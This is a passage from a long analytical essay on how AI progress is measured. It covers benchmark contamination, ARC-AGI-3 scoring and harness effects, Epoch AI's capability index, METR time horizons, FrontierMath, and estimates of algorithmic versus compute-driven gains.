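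This debate was about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to progress over time. Steady gains on each step would produce a steep rise in success on long tasks, so such a rise isn't by itself evidence of a feedback loop. It could still help start one, because if research consists of long chains of steps, AI could go from useless to useful for research within a few model releases, even if its underlying skills improve at a constant rate.

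### What changed with language models

Researchers who competed on ImageNet mostly trained their models on the same photographs, so one model couldn't outscore another because its training data included more of the test material. Outsiders usually don't know what text a language model was trained on, and if that text included the test questions and answers, the model may be able to reproduce them.

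ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles from an earlier ARC benchmark as grids of numbers, without mentioning the benchmark or the colours that the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. It had clearly trained on ARC material, though not necessarily on the secret test puzzles.

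Keeping the test puzzles secret also doesn't stop a developer from training a model on close imitations. The model can invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, and the developer can then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles contain little that is new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not.

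Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call the broader problem "training on the test task". Developers can prepare a model for multiple-choice exams or school mathematics without having the test questions. To measure the effect, the researchers gave dozens of open-weight models the same extra training on the relevant kind of task, then tested them again. Newer models had initially done better than older ones trained with similar amounts of compute, but most of that advantage disappeared after the extra training. Some sudden improvements with model size also became more gradual.

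Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less compute a model needs to reach the same benchmark score. On some tests, part of the apparent improvement in methods was better preparation for the test, which makes these estimates less reliable. That preparation may still make the model more useful to a customer who wants help with school mathematics, but the resulting gains are weaker evidence that it will do better at anything else.

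Companies can also choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The website's operators disputed parts of the paper, but the same problem arises whenever companies test many versions and publish only the best score.

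Faulty questions can also lower scores. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check models' fixes for 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly, but differently from what the tests required, might therefore score only about 84%. A score well above that could mean that the model had seen the expected solutions, and OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

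The automatic tests also accept many repairs that software maintainers would reject, which is the problem Reed raised about isolated laboratories. A SWE-bench score can therefore contain errors in both directions, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

Errors in benchmark scores distort the measured pace of progress mainly when they change over time. If leaked test questions add 5 points to every model's score, the trend stays the same. But if developers prepare for a test more and more after it comes out, scores will rise faster than ability.

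### How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for practice and 110 private ones, half of which ARC Prize uses to test frontier models. The private games are harder and mostly use different rules, so a developer gains less by practising on the public ones. A program can check whether the player has won, which avoids many of the problems with SWE-bench. But the scores depend heavily on decisions unrelated to the model.

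ARC Prize has changed how it scores ARC-AGI-3. At launch, it compared each model with the second-best of ten human players on each level. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* instead uses a player near the middle of those who finished the level, and gives some extra credit for beating that player. The scores in the launch table also changed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, and from third place to first. Both scores are tiny, and other test settings may have differed, but the change shows that the early ranking was weak evidence of which model was better.

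The scoring rule also makes scores rise steeply, because a player must finish each level to reach the next and later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels and a model plays as efficiently as the human on every level it finishes. If it has a 20% chance of finishing each level it reaches, its average score will be about 2%. The average rises to about 12% at a 50% chance, 46% at 80%, and 83% at 95%.

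Squaring the model's efficiency can make the rise even steeper, but this probably explains less of the recent gains than it seems to. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Most of the improvement in 2026 therefore seems to come from models understanding more of the games.

People don't score 100% under this rule either. By saying that humans can solve all the games, ARC Prize means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

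### One model, twelve scores

The harness makes an even bigger difference. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The model could clearly read the screen and choose moves, but some of the strategy came from the people who built the harness.

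In July, OpenAI switched on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol that changed only what the model could remember. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The better-known comparison of 38.3% with the official 7.8% exaggerates the effect, because the 7.8% is for the harder private games.

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple setup and lets it write notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter also uses the developer's memory features. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the hidden reasoning and summarise long histories. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

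| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model can therefore score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. The amount of reasoning makes little difference with the adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness, where the model oddly does better with no reasoning than with a little. The best adapter score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard score.

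TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The comparison with the memory features switched on is less clean, because Sol's 38.3% was on the easier public games and Astra's 99.9% was on the harder private ones. Astra did much better either way, though the size of the gain depends on the harness.

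TNW's headline is a little unfair to the model, though. The adapter lets Astra keep what it has already worked out, without telling it how to play. Other harnesses contain human strategies. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such scores can be meaningless. A rough way to distinguish the two kinds is to ask whether the same harness would help with a task its designers had never thought about.

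The scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are hard to interpret. Entrants report their own results on the public games, and in April and May 2026 these included 5.2%, 38.1%, 63.1% and 95.3%. ARC Prize submitted the highest, using a harness that it says contains as much human intelligence as possible. Official scores had been below 1% in March, so a chart that mixed the two lists would falsely show a huge leap in ability.

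Something similar may apply to a later claim by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness. It reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. If the reported score came from the private games, a model from July could already do nearly everything Astra did in September, given the right software. The claim is much less impressive if the score came from the public games.

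*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), an October paper that uses ARC-AGI-3, counts a changed game description, missing images or an extra tool as a different test, even if the underlying puzzle is the same. It sensibly compares models only when the description, images and tools all match.

Official scores from the months in between also make Astra's result look less isolated. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8, followed by 7.8% for Sol. He noted in the summer that if the trend continued, models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, before Astra came out. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change". He may be right, but the scores fit a rapid climb over several releases at least as well as a single jump.

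Astra's nearly perfect score shows that it can learn unfamiliar games with little practice. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. That is more than most people would have predicted in March. But the score doesn't mean that Astra can do anything a person can. ARC Prize declined to call it artificial general intelligence because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

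### Why benchmarks worked, and why they might stop

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks but asks why they helped the field so much. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers broke the rules about protecting test data and still made real progress.

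He argues that benchmarks reliably showed which model was better, but not how good it was. Models that did well on CIFAR-10 tended to do well on ImageNet, and those that did well on ImageNet tended to do well on other image sets. Researchers also built a set called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

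This also explains how Donoho's contests could work without perfect tests. A researcher choosing between two methods only needs to know which is better. But rankings aren't enough to measure the pace of progress. They show that a new model beats an old one, but not whether it is ahead by a month's work or a year's.

Hardt thinks even the rankings are now at risk of becoming unreliable, partly because models have had different preparation for the test. He compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed more than a stronger one. His remedy, which he tested with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner, is to give every model the same practice first. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but they need the company's cooperation for closed ones.

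Another difficulty arises when people combine a model's results on many tasks into one ranking, as they often do now that a single model can do many tasks. Adding a model to the ranking can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks A won, and between B and A on the other two. A's average place worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

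Averaging scores instead of rankings avoids this problem, but then somebody has to choose the tasks. In autumn 2026 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score, switched to a mix with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. The new mix may well be a better test, but the drop doesn't mean the models got worse.

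It also becomes harder to find people who can mark the answers as models overtake them. Researchers have started using other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. A sample marked by people can correct some of this bias. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would. A test that needs 1,000 human-marked answers without a model judge would still need at least 500 with one.

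Developers can avoid judges by using tasks that a program can mark, such as games and many coding problems. But the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours tidy tasks over messy ones. He thinks this helps explain why the AI systems people use inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. If he is right, scores on these tests could keep rising quickly while AI improves much more slowly at ordinary work.

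## The record of progress from ImageNet to 2026

For judging how fast AI is improving, a series of benchmark scores over several years is much more useful than a single score, because we can see whether the newest result departs from the earlier trend. Among older results, two of the best candidates for a jump above the trend are AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest and AlphaFold's wins in protein structure prediction in 2018 and 2020.

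### AlexNet

In the yearly ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at what each photograph showed, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. The table gives the winner's error rate.

| Year | Winning error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 46% |
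| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

AlexNet cut the error rate by more than a third in one year. But AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no jump of more than ten years, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4, or about 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of 2.9 years. The same calculation gives 4.1 years with the logarithm and 5.7 with the inverse.

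These sizes are very rough because the earlier trend is based on only two contests. If the 2011 winner had got 27.3% of the photographs wrong instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have counted as an eleven-year jump.

Over the five years after AlexNet, the winning error fell by an average of 33% a year, almost as much as in 2012, the year AlexNet won. So 2012 looks more like the start of faster progress than a one-time jump. The series has no scores from before 2010, so we can't use it to test Donoho's claim of a rupture between the 2000s and the 2010s.

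Comparing programs with people makes the progress look more sudden. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that image classifiers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three to match a trained one. The gap between untrained and trained people is small compared with how much the programs had already improved, so even steady progress would have closed it quickly.

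### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a stronger candidate. In CASP, the protein contest, organisers measure the percentage of a protein's building blocks that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

For a decade, the best entrants' median scores on the hardest proteins stayed between roughly 30 and 40. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 58.9 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87.0 in 2020. If we generously assume that scores had been rising by a point a year, the 2018 result was about 17 years ahead of that trend, and the 2020 result added another 26 years to the lead.

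But DeepMind was only partly responsible for the 2018 gain, since the next two teams scored over 52 with related methods, making about two thirds of the same gain. If the 2020 result is instead compared with the rate of progress between 2016 and 2018, it is only about one year ahead, which makes it a continuation of a new, faster trend. The maximum score is 100, so scores couldn't keep rising at that rate long enough to show which description is better.

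AlphaFold is still the best case for a jump, since both of its results pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold when measured against the older trend. But the jump was in one scientific task, so we can't infer from it whether AI in general was advancing suddenly.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

To follow general progress for longer, researchers need to connect old tests with new ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is then

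1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If a is 0.1, models 10, 20 and 30 points above that difficulty should score 73%, 88% and 95%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

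The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that a step from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. This matters for any claim that progress has sped up, because stretching the top of the scale would make a steady trend look faster. The index is a log-odds scale, so a steady rise of 14 points a year quadruples the odds of success each year on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1.

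### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested whether the rate of progress changed between December 2021 and December 2025. It took the 17 models that set a new record when they came out and fitted their scores first with one straight line, then with two lines joined at a bend. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose the one that left the smallest errors.

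The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used AIC, a measure that penalises a curve for each extra adjustable number. On that measure, the evidence favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1. Because there are only 17 data points, a standard correction for small samples reduces this to 4 to 1 or less, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

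The size and date of the change are also uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times for the speed-up, and between March 2023 and August 2024 for its start.

Progress has roughly kept up the faster rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. Epoch AI's trend, based on data from just before Astra's release, projected a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored less than two points above that projection, which put it about six weeks ahead of the trend.

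Epoch AI's index is a useful check on benchmarks that show more dramatic gains. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both released in July 2026, and their official ARC-AGI-3 scores were 7.8% and 30.2%. Opus 5's large gain was on one kind of task, and on Epoch's index the two models scored 161.1 and 161.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch AI suggests that the bend came from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, and from the reinforcement learning that companies use to train them. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

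Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to earlier data and tested how well it predicted the following months, so that a curve could not score well just by fitting the past. Three measures showed a speed-up: the index, METR's time horizon (a measure of how long a task AI can complete) and a combination of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines best described all three, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

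In the later data, reasoning models improve by about 14 points a year and the others by about 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for the others. That gap equals nine months of progress at the older rate, so the change was a small jump followed by a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that METR's faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024, half a year before the first reasoning model. A jump in the data would help explain this early date, because fitting two connected lines to a jump places the bend too early. Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards.

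Reasoning models probably explain part of the acceleration, but they can't explain all of it, because the same article notes that several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend. In Epoch AI's data, the top score among these models rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the 11 months before GPT-4.5. Either something was already speeding up progress in these models, or the year after GPT-4 was unusually slow.

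The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. The measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, fields where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models in them. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

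*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* adds that a shared measurement flaw might have caused the bend in both the index and METR's measure, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It mostly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do many of them and records how long they take. Then it has an AI system try each task, usually six times, and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success changes with the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

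Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever the task takes a person twice as long, and its 50% horizon is two hours. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the task length must be halved twice to reach 80%. The system's 80% horizon is then only 30 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long AI can work independently. AI often finishes faster than a person would. Nor does the horizon mean that AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR pays to do the tasks don't know the project beforehand, so someone who already works on it might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

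### Three growth rates from one series

The time horizon has grown greatly by any calculation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. But the growth rate depends on where the calculation starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times on its original tasks and on a larger set that METR introduced in January 2026.

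| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

If the horizon had followed one exponential since 2019, every row would show about the same doubling time. The shorter times in the lower rows suggest that growth has sped up, as does Epoch AI's index, but they are based on fewer models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points.

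The later windows give shorter doubling times partly because they start after a flat stretch. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the original's. Using only the end points, the doubling time from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is 151 days. Starting with the November version shortens it to 116 days, even though the later progress is the same. A forecaster will prefer the later start if they expect no more slow stretches, and the earlier one otherwise.

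Predictions depend heavily on which growth rate is used. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, about a month of work, takes 3.8 doublings. That would take two years at the rate since 2019 but 11 months at the rate since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed its task set. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

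A correction in March 2026 mattered less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a curve-fitting error had inflated recent models' horizons, and that fixing it lowered them by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. The correction and the addition of several newer models therefore barely changed the trend.

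### Too few long tasks

A bigger problem is that AI has improved beyond what the tasks can measure well. The January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Opus 4.5's interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the true figure could plausibly have been half the estimate or more than double it.

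Even the middle of the range had few tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours long, the range that the best models were passing through that year. It adds that the topics were public, so a laboratory could have trained for similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the measurements show the trend over several years but are too noisy to show changes over shorter periods. They don't clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

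In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Globaia gives the longest horizon as roughly 17 hours, so the chart can't show whether progress changed after that spring. METR (2026) had already published a note in January on the method's limits, in which one of its main authors worried that people overstate the measurements' precision. He still believed in the core results, and that seems right. The task shortage makes recent changes hard to see, but it doesn't cast much doubt on a rise from minutes to hours.

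### Solving FrontierMath

A difficult benchmark can also go from nearly impossible to solved in little more than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

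The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5% of the set would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones, still far below 97.6%.

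A benchmark score can rise suddenly without a jump in ability. Under Epoch AI's formula, the score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.35 goes from 5% to 95% while a model's capability rises by about 17 points on the index, the same as the gain from GPT-5 to Astra. The rise can be very sudden when a test's problems are all similarly hard, because steadily improving models solve almost none of them until they reach that level and almost all of them soon after.

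The result shows that AI can now solve difficult problems that it couldn't solve in mid-2025, but it doesn't measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem or work out a theory with no single answer to check.

### A second speed-up?

In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic that suggests another acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

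METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but the speed-up may be smaller than it appears. METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

The study includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one step at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading. Outsiders can't test those models, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder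 Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models provide a partial check. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. No Claude model in the data beat Fable 5 that summer, so extending the second period to 1 September lowers its rate to 17 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast as the first period. Both figures point to some acceleration, but including a few months without a new record removes more than half of it.

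Mythos may have been a small jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the claim in its title, which would be a jump of about six months by AI Impacts' measure. It suggests that Mythos might have been an unusually large model for Anthropic, in which case progress could slow again. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more for its internal tests, which would raise its own scores more than Epoch AI's. A six-month jump would be worth noticing, but it is one-twentieth of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

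### How forecasters fared

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. The forecaster had set this estimate above what the long-run trend implied, but it soon looked too low. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early February, and even at the slow rate of growth since 2019, that would become about 38 hours by the end of the year. However, the 12-hour figure came from the part of METR's test with the fewest tasks, and the forecaster doesn't take it literally.

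The METR study of Anthropic was also a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for the overall acceleration was well above that, but the bottom of its range was 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's, so the study doesn't clearly refute him.

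Another set of forecasts is harder to judge. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance that progress would accelerate threefold if AI came to beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert's estimate was 20.5%, and the median superforecaster's was 18%. AI hasn't clearly met that condition, so the forecasts could still turn out to be reasonable.

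Steady progress can still surprise forecasters. Suppose the horizon grows sevenfold every year, and a forecaster predicts 3.6-fold growth each time. Every result will be almost twice her forecast. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters have the rate wrong. If progress had jumped, forecasts would have been fairly accurate until one result landed far from them.

### Could these series show a singularity?

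Suppose the horizon is two hours and the next doubling takes 131 days. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 131 days. If growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking 90% as long as the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, or about three and a half years.

After 355 days, the hyperbola reaches 16 hours, where METR's tasks run out, and the exponential reaches 13 hours. The two curves imply completely different futures, but at that point they are still only about 20% apart, a much smaller gap than the width of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5.

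METR's first paper found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but its data ended in March 2025, before most of the recent speed-up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements can't be used to tell different growth curves apart. Epoch AI also tried a hyperbola when it compared growth curves in April 2026. Several accelerating curves predicted each measure about as well as the best one, so Epoch AI couldn't say precisely how progress was growing.

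To test for a singularity, Epoch AI fitted a hyperbola to the logarithm of METR's time horizon instead of to the horizon itself. A curve whose logarithm goes to infinity as 1/(T − t) grows far faster as it nears T than an ordinary hyperbola in hours. Even if that curve had predicted badly, the ordinary hyperbola might still fit.

These series are much better at ruling out large jumps than a hyperbola, which begins gradually. At 14 points a year, ten extra years of progress would put a model about 140 points above Epoch AI's trend, and Astra was less than two points above it. To detect a hyperbola in time horizons, METR would need many tasks that take people weeks and reliable human times for them. Collecting even one such time means paying an expert for weeks.

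## How much is due to sharing, computing power and new methods

Epoch AI's index shows how fast AI has improved, but not why. Researchers who study the causes usually divide progress into growth in training compute and algorithmic progress, which means better methods that need less compute for the same performance. Their studies don't measure sharing separately, so they can't directly confirm or refute Donoho's theory.

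### Effective compute

Suppose a company uses 5 times as much compute this year as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much compute to get the same result. With last year's methods, the company would have needed 15 times last year's compute to train a model as good as this year's. Researchers call this a 15-fold increase in effective compute.

Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. On that scale, compute accounts for 59% of the growth (log 5 / log 15) and methods for 41% (log 3 / log 15). If both keep growing at these rates for three years, effective compute grows 3,375-fold, with compute contributing a factor of 125 and methods a factor of 27.

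Researchers measure compute and performance, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and credit the rest to methods. If they underestimate how much compute helps, they overestimate how fast methods are improving.

### Why the estimates vary so much

The best-known early estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula in which a model's error falls as the model gets larger, as it trains on more text, and as the years pass. The effect of the passing years is its measure of better methods. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which makes methods 2.7 times as efficient each year.

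If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. A second calculation, which averages what each factor adds when the factors are introduced in different orders, put compute's share at 60% to 95%.

Ho and colleagues did not observe a 22,000-fold gain directly in their data. They also warn that the effects of scale and new methods are hard to separate, because developers scaled up and adopted new methods at the same time, and that their formula counts better training text as a better method.

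Earlier work on image recognition had already shown that such estimates can vary greatly with the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a threefold improvement a year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, or about a 250,000-fold improvement a year, but this rate was based on little data because hardly any models had reached 88%.

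In December 2025, Epoch AI made a new estimate from the capability scores behind its index. It used the formula C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, it needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. It had enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

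Averaging the three gave a sixfold improvement in methods a year. But the Llama 2 models gave fourfold, the Llama 3.1 models gave 20-fold, and the full range was 1- to 50-fold. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, so under the formula, more of the overall progress came from methods. Epoch AI couldn't explain the difference between the models.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the scale Epoch AI used. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. But the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

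Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from early 2026, found published estimates of improvement from new methods ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, including improvements in the later stages of training that most of the estimates leave out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a general knowledge test, which implies an improvement of two to five times a year.

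*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the rate that matters to developers trying to catch up. For models from 2023 to 2025, the estimated fall is 16-fold or roughly 60-fold each year, depending on how results for different capability levels are averaged.

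A reader objected under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had driven the result, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. The author removed both models and still got averages of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the reader withdrew that objection. But results for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither average is very reliable. Later models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks.

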